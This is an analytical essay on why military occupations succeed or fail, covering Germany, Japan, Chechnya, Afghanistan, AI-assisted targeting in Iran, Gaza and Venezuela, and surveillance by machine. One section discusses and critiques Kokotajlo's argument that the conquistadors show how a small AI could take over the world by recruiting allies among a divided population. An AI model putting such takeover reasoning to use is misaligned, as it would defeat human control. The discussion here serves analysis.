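Edelstein thinks that occupations succeed when the population needs help to rebuild, when occupier and occupied fear the same outside enemy, and when people believe the occupier's promise to leave. The table shows how his cases divide, except for four in which the need for help was unclear.

| Condition | Success | Mixed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population needed help | 5 | 0 | 2 |
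| Population did not need help | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Shared outside enemy | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| No shared outside enemy | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Credible promise to leave | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Partly credible promise | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Promise not credible | 0 | 2 | 10 |

In all seven cases the occupation began in the 1940s, and the shared enemy was nearly always the Soviet Union or, for North Korea, the United States. The shared enemy could therefore look decisive because of something else that was special about those years. Edelstein also rated the conditions himself, knowing how each occupation had ended, and he acknowledges that success makes people more likely to feel they need the occupation.

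Comparisons within the same years are more informative. John McCloy, who ran the American occupation of West Germany from 1949, recalled that Americans could do no wrong in Berlin, where the Soviet army was close, but met more criticism farther west. Austria had two sets of occupiers for the same ten years. The Soviet Union kept about 200,000 troops in the east, at least twice as many as the Western powers had in the west, and still could not get Austrians to vote communist. Most Austrians wanted a democracy with an open economy, which was also what the Western powers wanted.

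### Replacing a government

A conqueror can also force out a country's effective leader but leave the country formally sovereign. Monten and Downes (2013), in *Forced to Be Free?*, examined 70 such cases from the twentieth century to see whether the countries became more democratic. On average, these countries gained little democracy compared with similar countries that had kept their leaders.

Removing only the leader worked worst. Sponsoring elections and building institutions helped mainly in countries that were already fairly rich, had few ethnic divisions and had some experience of representative government. *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, a Belfer Center brief by the same two political scientists, says that weak, poor states are the easiest to overthrow but the least likely to become democracies afterwards.

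Reviewing Monten and Downes's work in *Article Review 26*, Peceny (2014) accepts most of this but doubts the choice of cases. The full list of 107 regime changes since 1816 leaves out foreign interventions that ended civil wars, American pressure on friendly dictatorships (some of which became democracies), and failed attempts to overthrow a government. Peceny suspects that these omissions roughly cancel out. In the simplest comparison, efforts to build institutions are associated with more democracy. The result becomes doubtful only when Monten and Downes compare each country with similar ones.

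Democracy is a poor measure of control, however. The United States backed coups that restored the Shah in Iran in 1953 and brought Augusto Pinochet to power in Chile in 1973. Neither man built a democracy, but the Shah ruled as an American ally for 25 years and Pinochet governed for 17. Civil war is a better sign that control has failed. More than 40 per cent of states have a civil war within ten years of a foreign-imposed regime change, according to Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, an excerpt from an essay by Downes. Some would have had one anyway, since foreign powers often intervene in countries already unstable.

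### Conquest for profit

In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), Peter Liberman studied conquerors who wanted to exploit a population, whether or not it liked them. His cases include the German occupations of Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War and of Western Europe in the Second, Japan's empire in East Asia, and Soviet rule in Eastern Europe. He found that ruthless conquerors made large profits from modern industrial societies and faced little effective resistance. By his estimate, a conquered industrial country is worth about half as much to the conqueror's economy as a committed ally.

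Liberman argues that modern societies are easier to coerce, although many people had expected their stronger nationalism to make them harder to control. A factory worker depends on wages, rations and coal that an occupier can cut off, whereas a peasant who grows his own food can hide some of it and ignore the government. Industrial countries also have railways, tax offices and police forces, which a conqueror can use if the staff keep coming to work.

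Germany mostly kept control of occupied France. Between 1940 and 1944, the Vichy government's payments to Germany were among the largest international transfers on record. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* calculates that funding them required the French to consume 16 per cent less for twenty years.

The Germans were far more brutal in Poland, Yugoslavia and the occupied Soviet Union than in Western Europe, yet got much less per person there, so ruthlessness alone does not explain their success in the West. The economies of these countries were poorer. Their people also had less reason to collaborate with an occupier who planned to enslave or kill many of them, and large partisan movements formed in the forests and mountains.

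In *Vassals can be good for you* (Times Higher Education, 1996), the historian Alex Danchev objected that Liberman defines profit too narrowly. Germany's conquests brought other great powers into war against it, and those powers destroyed its government. Liberman accepts that most expansion is dangerous for this reason. This is a strong objection to conquest as a policy, but it also supports Liberman's view of control, because German rule in Western Europe ended mainly because of foreign armies. It lasted only four years, so nobody knows whether the French would have kept working for Germany for decades.

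### Five conquests compared

Soviet rule in Eastern Europe lasted more than forty years. The table compares it with two successful American occupations, a failed one, and Russia's reconquest of Chechnya, a mostly Muslim republic in the Caucasus.

| | Military victory | Control | Local partners | Force | Outside powers | Cost to the conqueror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Nearly six years of war | 1945–52, then an ally | Anti-Nazi politicians, civil servants | About 400,000 troops | Shared fear of the Soviet Union | Expensive, but little violence after the surrender |
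| Japan | Nearly four years of war | 1945–52, then an ally | The emperor and the bureaucracy | 450,000 troops at first | Shared fear of the Soviet Union | Japan paid twice as much towards it as it received in American aid |
| Soviet Eastern Europe | Nearly four years of war | About 1945–89 | Communist parties, secret police | Large garrisons; invasions in 1956 and 1968 | Fear of Germany, mainly in Poland and Czechoslovakia | Arms race with NATO, later subsidies |
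| Chechnya | About four months to take the capital | Since 2000 | The Kadyrov family | Roughly 80,000 troops or more; mass bombardment | Rebels got little foreign help | Thousands of soldiers killed, continuing subsidies |
| Afghanistan | Two months | 2001–21, never complete | Northern warlords, elected governments | Peak of about 100,000 American troops | Pakistan sheltered the Taliban | Almost 2,500 American soldiers killed, about $2 trillion |

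Conquerors tended to have the firmest control where victory had taken longest. Edelstein suggests this is partly because a long, destructive war discredits the old regime and leaves people needing help. But rich, well-organised states also take longer to defeat, and they have more that a victor can use afterwards. When Emperor Hirohito announced Japan's surrender, his soldiers and officials obeyed him. The Americans knew little about Japan or its language, so they kept the ministries running and dismissed only about 200,000 people. They also succeeded in Germany, where they ruled more directly, so the style of rule probably mattered less than having competent officials.

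Preparation helped the US occupy Germany and Japan. During the Second World War, the US Army had sent officers to universities such as Yale to learn German and Japanese history, languages and administration. But the army occupied South Korea in 1945 with poor leadership and no clear plan, and met much more opposition from Koreans, who had just escaped Japanese rule and wanted independence.

The Soviet Union controlled Eastern Europe through local communists who depended on its troops to stay in power. It sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and for years afterwards people in neighbouring countries expected the same if they rebelled. Decades of fear had created little loyalty, so when it became clear in 1989 that Mikhail Gorbachev would not send troops again, most of the communist governments fell within months, even though the Soviet garrisons were still there.

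In Chechnya, Russia lost one war and won the next against many of the same fighters. It invaded in 1994, took the ruined capital, Grozny, and withdrew in 1996 after rebels recaptured the city. It invaded again in 1999 with a larger force and more support at home. This time it found an effective partner in Akhmad Kadyrov, a Muslim cleric who had fought on the rebel side and broken with its Islamists. Rebels assassinated him in 2004, but his son Ramzan took over his militia and later the Chechen presidency. The militia recruited many former rebels and punished the relatives of men who kept fighting.

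Jason Lyall compared village searches by Russian soldiers with similar searches by pro-Moscow Chechens. Insurgents made about 40 per cent fewer attacks after the Chechen searches than after the Russian ones. The Chechens knew who belonged to which family, so their threats were more believable. Lyall also found that attacks fell in villages that Russian artillery had shelled more or less at random, which is evidence against Kalyvas's view that indiscriminate punishment backfires. But Chechnya had only about a million people, and Russia claimed it as its own territory and made clear that it meant to stay. The Russian government also accepted killing on a scale that few occupiers today would.

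In late 2001, Americans and local allies overthrew the Taliban, the Islamist movement that governed Afghanistan. Many Afghans were tired of war and glad to see the Taliban go. Some Taliban leaders offered to surrender if they were left in peace, but the US government refused, and the settlement that followed excluded them. By 2004 there were about 23,000 foreign troops in the country, roughly one for every thousand Afghans. The Taliban recovered in Pakistan and returned to Afghanistan.

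After 2009, additional troops pushed the Taliban out of many districts, but the United States had already said when it would start to leave. Edelstein had warned in 2004 that a believable deadline encourages opponents to wait. In 2020 the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban to withdraw completely. Afghan commanders and village elders began making their own deals with the Taliban, who took Kabul in August 2021, nine days after capturing their first provincial capital. The United States had partners throughout those twenty years, but by the end many of them doubted that the Afghan government would survive without American help.

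### Cortés and Pizarro

The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru are exceptions to the pattern of quick victory and weak control. A few hundred Spaniards defeated two empires within a few years, and Spain ruled both countries for almost three centuries.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. The Aztec Empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000. Cortés allied with the Aztecs' enemies, above all the city-state of Tlaxcala, then entered the capital as a guest and took the emperor hostage. In 1520 its people rose against him, and he lost many of his men as he fled. He returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, and took the city after a siege of almost three months.

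Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The emperor Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his brother. Pizarro invited him to a meeting, ambushed his retinue and captured him. He gave orders through Atahualpa for months before killing him. The Spaniards then ruled through another Inca prince, Manco, until he escaped and rebelled. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco, the imperial capital. The last Inca stronghold held out in the mountains until 1572.

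In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the research group AI Impacts, used these conquests to argue that a small AI could take over the world in mildly favourable circumstances. The conquerors had a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the countries they invaded, and fought each other as well as the locals. Their steel, horses and guns were better than native weapons but did not make them invincible. Kokotajlo argued that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment would probably not have conquered Mexico. He concluded that the Spaniards also had better strategy and diplomacy, mainly because they had more experience of invading unfamiliar societies. An AI might get the same advantage from greater intelligence.

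Kokotajlo's third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, who led Portugal's seizure of ports around the Indian Ocean in the same period, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannon. Kokotajlo had never heard of Albuquerque, but guessed that there would be a third conqueror of this kind and went looking for one. That is better than choosing only famous cases, but he was still looking for successes. Albuquerque also failed to take Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea. Holding a port is much easier than governing an empire, because a fleet can supply the fort.

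#### Disease and allies

Several readers objected that European diseases had defeated the Aztecs and Incas. Smallpox had probably killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac before Pizarro's invasion, and his death led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Albuquerque, and that the two empires would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards after losing nine-tenths of their people. His critics answered that a society with such losses keeps less than a tenth of its strength, because its chain of command breaks down. Kokotajlo first limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the limit after reading three long histories.

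The critics' case that disease explains Spain's conquests is stronger for Peru than for Mexico. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, after Cortés had entered Tenochtitlan and captured the emperor, so it cannot explain how he got in. It later killed the next emperor and weakened the city before the siege, but it also killed Cortés's allies. Most of the deaths from disease came in the decades after the conquest, so disease explains Spain's long rule better than its victories.

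Native allies are a bigger problem for the precedent. They made up about 99 per cent of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan. One could describe the war as a revolt against the Aztecs that a few Spaniards joined, and the Tlaxcalans may well have thought that they were using Cortés. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave a few months after the essay, Kokotajlo made the allies part of his argument. He called military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you", in which each victory brings allies for the next. This account is more convincing than the picture of 500 men beating millions, but it also makes success depend on finding a divided society. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler exploited the Spaniards' own quarrels in the same way, and thinks cunning is only part of the answer.

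When he was also asked about conquistadors who failed, he mentioned expeditions that starved and said that the Americas had no other major empires. But the Spaniards had far more trouble with peoples who had no empire. The Mapuche of southern Chile had no emperor to kidnap and no capital to seize. They killed two Spanish governors, and after 1598 they drove the settlers out of every town south of the Biobío River. The last independent Maya kingdom survived until 1697. Cortés and Pizarro won quickly in part because millions of people were already used to obeying a single court, which the Spaniards could capture.

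#### Why Spanish rule lasted

In the first decades of Spanish rule, most people in Mexico paid tribute to the same local lords as before, and the lords passed some of it to Spaniards instead of Aztecs. Spain could not have replaced the lords, since few Spaniards spoke the local languages. Tlaxcala kept its own government and received privileges that other towns did not. In Peru, the Spaniards took over the Incas' system of compulsory labour and used it to mine silver. Spain spent little on its American empire and took out so much that prices rose across Europe.

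Meanwhile, epidemics killed most of the native population. Estimates vary widely, but central Mexico may have lost 80 or 90 per cent of its people within a century. Anyone who might have organised a revolt was living through repeated epidemics, while settlers kept arriving from Spain. The settlers married locally, owned land and intended to stay, so rebels could not expect to outlast them as the Taliban outlasted the Americans. Rebels also had no friendly neighbouring power to arm or shelter them.

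Spanish control was looser than the maps suggest. Large areas paid no tribute, and revolts continued throughout the colonial period, including one in Peru in 1780 that killed tens of thousands of people. Spain lost both countries in the 1820s, after Napoleon's invasion of Spain had weakened the monarchy. Many leaders of the fight for independence were descendants of settlers.

Kokotajlo's examples support the claim that a small group with modest advantages can sometimes take over a large society if it can recruit most of its army there. They are weaker evidence that cunning keeps a population obedient, because Spain's empire lasted three hundred years despite many foolish governors.

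### Which conquests get studied

Failures such as Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan have produced far more books than quiet successes have. Writers also choose cases to explain a failure they already have in mind. *An Unlearned Lesson* (Jackson, 2026) examines five attempts at regime change in the Middle East because they involved misjudgments that Jackson also sees in the 2026 war against Iran. Choosing cases this way is reasonable for studying misjudgments, but it can't show how often regime change fails.

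The systematic studies avoid this problem, but their samples are biased because conquerors choose their targets. States mostly invade countries they expect to defeat, and some hold back because they foresee a difficult occupation. That was part of the reason the United States did not march on Baghdad in 1991, though it could have. If leaders judge well, the countries they occupy should be easier to control than average, yet most of the occupations Edelstein studied failed. On the other hand, the countries that are easiest to invade today tend to be poor and divided, so recent failures may make controlling a rich country look harder than it would be.

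### What the successes had in common

In every lasting success among these cases, the conqueror had local partners who could get others to obey and who expected to do well under the new order. Japanese officials kept their careers, Tlaxcalan nobles kept control of their town, and the Kadyrovs gained control of Chechnya. Hazelton found that successful counterinsurgency campaigns also relied on deals with local elites. The partners had to believe that the arrangement would last, but they did not have to be popular.

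People had different reasons for that belief. Spain and Russia had plainly come to stay. The Americans promised to leave Germany and Japan, but fear of the Soviet Union convinced people there that American protection would continue after the occupation ended. In Afghanistan, people expected the Americans to leave and the Taliban to return.

Outside powers mattered nearly as much. None of the successful conquerors faced a serious insurgency sheltered and supplied by a neighbouring state, as the Taliban were by Pakistan. France would probably have stayed under German rule much longer if Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had not been fighting Germany.

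The amount of violence varied far more. Russia flattened Grozny, whereas American troops in Japan rarely had to shoot after the surrender. But Japan had already lost more than two million people in the war, including those killed by two atomic bombs. Its calm suggests that when a government surrenders and its officials keep their jobs, most of the force may come before the occupation begins, not that an occupier can do without force.

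## What has AI-assisted warfare achieved in Gaza, Venezuela and Iran?

AI has made it much faster to find and attack military targets. Israel has used it for this in Gaza, and the United States used it in Iran in 2026 and reportedly in Venezuela. In all three places, the organisation that governed before the attack still governed most of the people months later. But the attackers had different aims, and neither tried to govern a whole country.

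### What the software does

An AI targeting system combines data from many sensors and reports, proposes and ranks targets, and passes them to people who decide whether to strike. Its main benefit is speed. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American forces could bomb a target within 20 minutes of detecting it. In 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs US Central Command (CENTCOM), said AI had cut some steps from hours or days to seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. An Air Force general said warnings of Iranian threats now reached cockpits in two or three seconds, down from 20 or 30 minutes. Both men were praising tools their own commands used, and neither figure comes from an independent test.

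The main American system in Iran was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The Washington Institute adds that Anthropic's language model Claude provided extra reasoning within Maven, and that a system from the arms company Anduril combined sensor data.

This software helps an officer choose what to hit next. Politicians and generals still judged for themselves whether hitting it would make a government give in.

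### The attack on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On the first day Israel killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, with the help of American intelligence, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026). American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists more than 11,000 targets struck by American forces in Iran by 28 March. CENTCOM reported more than 13,000 by 6 April, the 38th day, or about 340 a day. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 13,000 after one month, which is slightly too high.

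The first day's strikes are weaker evidence of AI's speed than they seem. WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* reported that CENTCOM had counted only about 1,250 targets struck after two days, so planners had probably prepared much of the opening list in advance. Fast software matters more against targets that appear without warning. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets had appeared this way, according to the news site LatestLY.

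On the day the war began, a strike also hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. It killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, O'Connor writes. American officials have told several news organisations that US forces were involved. According to those reports, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so AI's part remains unproven. People using an old map could have made the same mistake without AI. Larry Lewis, who used to advise the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often begin with a false assumption that nobody challenges, and that AI that merely copies existing procedures can speed up such errors.

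### Why the regime survived

President Trump told Iranians on the first day that once the bombing was over they should "take over your government". Doing so would be dangerous, because although American aircraft could destroy a headquarters of the Revolutionary Guard, the force that protects the regime, they could not protect protesters from the police.

The government also replaced its leader quickly. On 8 March a council of clerics named Khamenei's son Mojtaba as his successor. Mojtaba was reportedly hurt in the first strikes and had still not appeared in public by July, according to the Associated Press timeline in ABC News' *Is an Iran deal ‘over’ and war back on?* (2026).

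Iran had prepared for an attack like this one. In *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, Shuker and Milburn (2026) describe mosaic defence, a doctrine the Revolutionary Guard adopted in 2005. It spreads command among many local leaders so that they can keep fighting if the people at the top die. Saddam Hussein had also divided his army, but to protect himself from his own generals.

Iranian forces fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and took control of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Persian Gulf's exported oil passes. American planners had regarded the closure of the strait as a major risk for decades, but officials familiar with the planning said the administration had underestimated Iran's willingness to close it. They said the administration could probably have kept the strait open by sending warships there beforehand. In 2003, the government also had good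 warnings and did not act on them. More and faster target recommendations could not have corrected the mistake.

US officials disagree about how much of Iran's arsenal survived. In May, the Washington Post reported a confidential CIA estimate that Iran still had more than three-quarters of its mobile launchers and missiles. Medill, a student news service at Northwestern University, reported that Cooper told senators these figures were wrong and that the bombing had reduced Iran's arms industry by 90 per cent. Both claims could be partly true, since Iran could have lost factories but kept the weapons they had already made. In Air Force Times' *Iran military threat is diminished but not eliminated, CENTCOM chief says* (2026), Cooper acknowledged that Iran could still strike its neighbours, though he called this capability moderate or small.

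### Ceasefires and a failed agreement

The table lists the main diplomatic events. ABC News and the Associated Press cover the period up to early July, and *Timeline* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, continues to the end of August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | The United States and Iran announce a two-week ceasefire, which Trump later extends indefinitely |
| 11 April | Talks in Pakistan end without agreement |
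| 12 April | Trump announces a naval blockade |
| 17 June | The two presidents sign a 14-point memorandum and allow 60 days to negotiate a final agreement |
| 8 July | Trump declares the agreement "over" after Iranian attacks on ships and American retaliation |
| 18 July | An Iranian deputy foreign minister says that Iran has stopped carrying out its obligations |
| 24 July | Trump halts American strikes after 13 consecutive nights |
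| 17 August | The 60 days run out |
| Late September | Trump rejects an Iranian ceasefire proposal |
| 2 November | Iran offers to reopen the strait within two days if Washington meets its conditions |

In the June memorandum, the United States agreed to end its blockade and let Iran sell oil freely, while Iran agreed to dilute its highly enriched uranium and help reopen the strait. Tankers sailed through on 18 June (The Straits Times, *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain*, 2026). But *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz* (Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk, 2026) noted that the negotiators had put off deciding the future of Iran's nuclear programme. They also had not settled who would police the strait, and within three weeks the agreement broke down over attacks on ships there.

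### Running out of targets

In July, Cooper told his superiors that his forces had hit most of the targets designated for the previous two weeks of strikes around the Strait of Hormuz, as Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026) shows. O'Connor wrongly applies this to Iran as a whole. About 20 per cent of the targets chosen for the original campaign remained, and Cooper suggested that a return to full-scale war could deal with them. Otherwise, he saw no point in continuing the strikes.

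The Americans were also short of interceptors, the missiles that shoot down other missiles. Caine privately warned that this could make it harder to protect troops and allies. *Iran War Update* (Cicurel, Tobin and colleagues, 2026), published by a pro-Israel think tank in Washington, cites an NBC report that American forces were letting some Iranian missiles and drones through to save interceptors. Trump denied that there was a shortage. Faster targeting uses up a list of targets sooner, but it does not produce more interceptors.

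Cooper believed the strikes had greatly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships. But only seven commercial vessels passed through the strait on 26 July, two days after the bombing stopped, compared with more than 100 on a normal day before the war.

Both can be true, because a small risk is enough to deter tanker owners. Suppose Iran could once have hit half the ships in the strait, and bombing reduced this to one in fifty. That would be a great military success, but many owners would still refuse to send a crew and a cargo worth perhaps $150 million. A few survivors with mines and drones can therefore keep a strait dangerous, much as a few insurgents can keep a city dangerous.

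### Iran in December 2026

The Islamic Republic was still in power at the start of December. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported on 23 November that talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though far less intensely than in March. The Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, were also attacking Saudi oil facilities.

Each side was trying to outlast the other at sea. Trump had brought back the blockade, which had turned away 163 vessels by early December. He argued that it was choking Iran's economy so effectively that he needed neither a deal nor more bombing. Euronews' *Iran says it can reopen Hormuz in two days* (2026) reported that Iran had offered to open the strait on its own terms. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that Iran's top security official said on 4 December that its seven conditions were not negotiable.

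O'Connor wrote in late November that only a few tankers were risking the strait, but CENTCOM said it had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf in recent months, carrying 2 billion barrels of oil. Even spread over six months, that would be about 11 million barrels a day, roughly half the flow before the war. If CENTCOM's figure is right, the strait was dangerous but far from closed. Attacks on tankers continued, and American forces had destroyed two mine-laying drones within a week.

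### Who is winning?

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. He told O'Connor that targeting systems help an army hit as many valuable targets as possible but do not assess whether hitting them will bring success. He also warned that operators have very little time to check each recommendation.

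His criticism fits the official statements, which listed targets struck and ships sunk much as American commanders in Iraq had listed insurgents killed. Jackson also argues that Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, mistook military capability for the ability to achieve a political result, and expected too much from killing Iran's leaders. American intelligence officers reportedly believe that Mojtaba Khamenei is more willing to seek nuclear weapons than his father was. If they are right, the strike that killed his father, the most successful of the war, may have made it harder to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons, which was the war's main aim.

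Shuker and Milburn go further and claim that Iran was dictating the terms of the peace. That was already doubtful when they published it in mid-July, while American aircraft were bombing Iran every night. By December, Iran was under blockade and its conditions were still unmet. The war has also hurt Trump, who acknowledged that it had probably contributed to his party's defeats in the November elections.

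Eado Hecht and Eitan Shamir, two Israeli military scholars, think it is too early to name a winner. In The Algemeiner's *Was Israel’s War With Iran a Success?* (2026), they separate a war's military result from its effect on the wider political conflict, which may take years to become clear. They have a point, since Iran has lost much of its navy and a blockade can take a long time to work. But some of the aims were easier to judge. Trump wanted Iranians to replace their government, and after nine months they had not. He also wanted to end the nuclear programme, but the partial concession he obtained in June lapsed within weeks. Iran could also now bargain over the strait, which was open before the war.

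O'Connor's headline blames AI for this, but the former officials quoted in the article say the systems mostly did what their designers intended. With slower targeting, the same campaign would have hit fewer sites or taken longer, and Iran could still have closed the strait. The war is good evidence that faster target selection can't make up for a poor plan. We can learn little from it about AI that helps make the plan, because none is known to have done so.

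The war also can't show whether AI helps to govern a population, because the United States never tried to govern Iran. The war tested coercion and regime change from outside. Iran has about 90 million people, so an occupation would have needed 1.8 million soldiers and police at the often-cited ratio of 20 per 1,000 inhabitants. Iran's armed forces never collapsed, so the United States didn't win a decisive conventional victory either.

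### Gaza

In Gaza, Israel did send in a large army. The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, led an attack that killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Israel set out to destroy Hamas as an army and as a government.

Israeli forces in Gaza used several AI systems to recommend targets. Gospel proposed buildings, and Lavender marked people as suspected militants. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers in *+972 Magazine*, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. According to his report, officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. At that rate, about 3,700 people would have been marked by mistake. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said Lavender was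 a database that analysts checked against other information.

If Abraham's account is right, Lavender was an attempt to solve the identification problem by machine. But even an error-free list would not have stopped Hamas from replacing the people on it. In January 2025 Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, said Hamas had recruited almost as many new fighters as it had lost. By the end of that year, Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 dead, without separating fighters from civilians.

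A ceasefire began on 10 October 2025. Israeli troops kept just over half of Gaza, but nearly all of its two million people lived in the other part. Hamas's police returned to the streets there within days and killed members of rival armed groups. In November the UN Security Council approved a plan to put Gaza under a Board of Peace chaired by Trump, with an international force to provide security. In January 2026 a committee of Palestinian administrators, led by the former official Ali Shaath, was assigned to run daily affairs. Early that year the committee was still working from Cairo, while Hamas policed and taxed most of the population.

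Blaming the software for this would be unfair. Two years of war badly weakened Hamas as a military force, and AI probably sped that up, but nobody else was there to govern when the bombing stopped. Netanyahu had rejected the obvious local partner, the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, and Israel did not want to run Gaza itself.

### Venezuela

The American operation in Venezuela was much smaller. On 3 January 2026 aircraft struck air defences around the capital, Caracas, while special forces captured President Nicolás Maduro and flew him to New York to face drug charges. No American died. The Venezuelan government said about 100 people were killed.

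Trump announced that the United States would "run" Venezuela, but he left no troops there. Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president within two days, and the ministers in charge of the army and police initially kept their posts. Washington dealt with her instead of installing the opposition. It controlled the country's oil exports with a naval blockade and threatened a second attack if she did not cooperate. By the end of January, her government had begun to release political prisoners, and the legislature had opened the oil industry to private and foreign companies.

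In December Trump boasted that "we won the war in Venezuela in one day", CBS News' *Live Updates* reported. If the aim was to remove Maduro and obtain concessions on oil, he was largely right. He did this by leaving the old government in place to control the population, as the Americans had done in Japan. If he had wanted a democracy, the war would have achieved very little, since Maduro's party still ran the state.

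Iran's government also survived its leader's death, so having a government to negotiate with is not enough. Rodríguez needed only to change some policies to keep her position, and Venezuela had no equivalent of the Strait of Hormuz to close. Iran's new leaders were being asked to give up the weapons and alliances they relied on to survive, by countries that had just called for their overthrow.

AI's contribution to the raid is unclear. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the military had used Claude through Palantir's software, but did not establish what Claude was used for. American officials gave more credit to months of CIA surveillance and to an informant close to Maduro who could report his location.

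## Could machines do the watching, persuading and policing that control requires?

Machines can already do much of the watching and some of the persuading, but very little of the policing. Software can track millions of people through cameras and phone records, and chatbots are better than expert humans at changing opinions in a text conversation. But so far, soldiers and police officers have still had to make the arrests, and they can refuse.

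### Finding 20,000 people among 25 million

Suppose an occupier uses phone records, travel and faces on camera to look for 20,000 insurgents in a country of 25 million people, about the size of Iraq. The test catches 99 per cent of the insurgents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would find 19,800 insurgents but also flag about 250,000 innocent people, so if soldiers arrested everyone on the list, 13 arrests in 14 would be mistakes. They would also have about ten times as many prisoners as the coalition ever held in Iraq at one time, which was about 26,000 at most.

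The table shows what happens when the test improves, and when insurgents then learn to avoid it.

| Insurgents caught | Innocent people wrongly flagged | Insurgents on the list | Innocent people on the list | Insurgents as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 19,800 | about 250,000 | 7% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 19,800 | about 2,500 | 89% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 10,000 | about 2,500 | 80% |
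| 10% | 0.01% | 2,000 | about 2,500 | 44% |

Going from the first row to the second would transform an occupation, and AI could help by combining different kinds of evidence. If two tests each wrongly flag 1 per cent of innocent people, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will flag only one innocent person in 10,000. In practice the mistakes are often related. An insurgent's innocent brother phones him, lives in the same house and goes to the same funerals, so both tests are likely to flag the brother.

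Insurgents can also leave their phones at home and send messages by courier. This takes them off the list but leaves the innocent people on it. The occupier can make the test more sensitive to catch more insurgents, but that brings back the false alarms. It also can't easily measure the test's accuracy, because it has no list of real insurgents to check the results against, only a list of people it has arrested, some of whom are innocent.

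Even the first test would help a patient police force, because it would narrow the list of suspects from 25 million to 270,000. Detectives could treat a flag as a reason to investigate rather than to arrest, but this requires detectives who speak the language, and occupiers rarely have many.

Before October 2023, Israel watched Gaza with cameras, sensors and phone interception. Hamas's planners reportedly kept their discussions off ordinary phones. Israeli officers obtained a version of the plan more than a year before the attack, but thought Hamas could not carry it out. Better software might have detected preparations that the officers missed, but their superiors would still have had to believe the warning.

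### Computer ratings in Vietnam

During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to rate the loyalty of all of South Vietnam by computer. From July 1969, American advisers regularly answered 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy. A mainframe turned the answers into a grade from A (very secure) to E (very insecure), and planners used the grades to help decide where to bomb.

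The computer rounded its scores, so a hamlet with 4.4999 points on part of the test could receive a worse grade than an almost identical one with 4.5001. Hamlets just below a cut-off were more likely to be bombed than those just above it. Dell and Querubin (2017) compared the two groups in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* to estimate the effects of the bombing.

The bombing helped the insurgents. Compared with no bombing, an average amount of bombing raised the chance that a village had a local guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points. Overall, 38 per cent of villages had one. Bombing also made the communists' political organisation more likely to be active and the local government 25 percentage points less likely to collect taxes. It worsened security, which lowered the village's security grade in the next quarter and made further bombing more likely.

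Dell and Querubin found that large changes in a hamlet's rating went with real changes in its security. But the formula used probabilities that officers had guessed in a survey, and their guesses varied widely. More importantly, a pilot could not learn from a rating of a whole hamlet which residents were insurgents, and even if he had known, his bombs would have hit their neighbours too.

The result applies to bombing with little information, because planners would have bombed well-identified targets whatever the grade. It conflicts with Lyall's finding that random shelling reduced attacks in Chechnya. A modern system can pick out one house, as Israel's targeting software did in Gaza, which removes part of the problem. But there is still a feedback loop in which a machine recommends an action, the action makes things worse, and the machine recommends more of it.

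### Mobile phones in Iraq

Mobile phones helped the insurgents' opponents in Iraq, although many people had expected the opposite. Insurgents did use phones to coordinate attacks and set off bombs, and even threatened phone companies for building masts too slowly. Fewer than one Iraqi in ten lived within range of a signal at the start of 2004. By early 2009, the largest phone company alone had more than 10 million subscribers.

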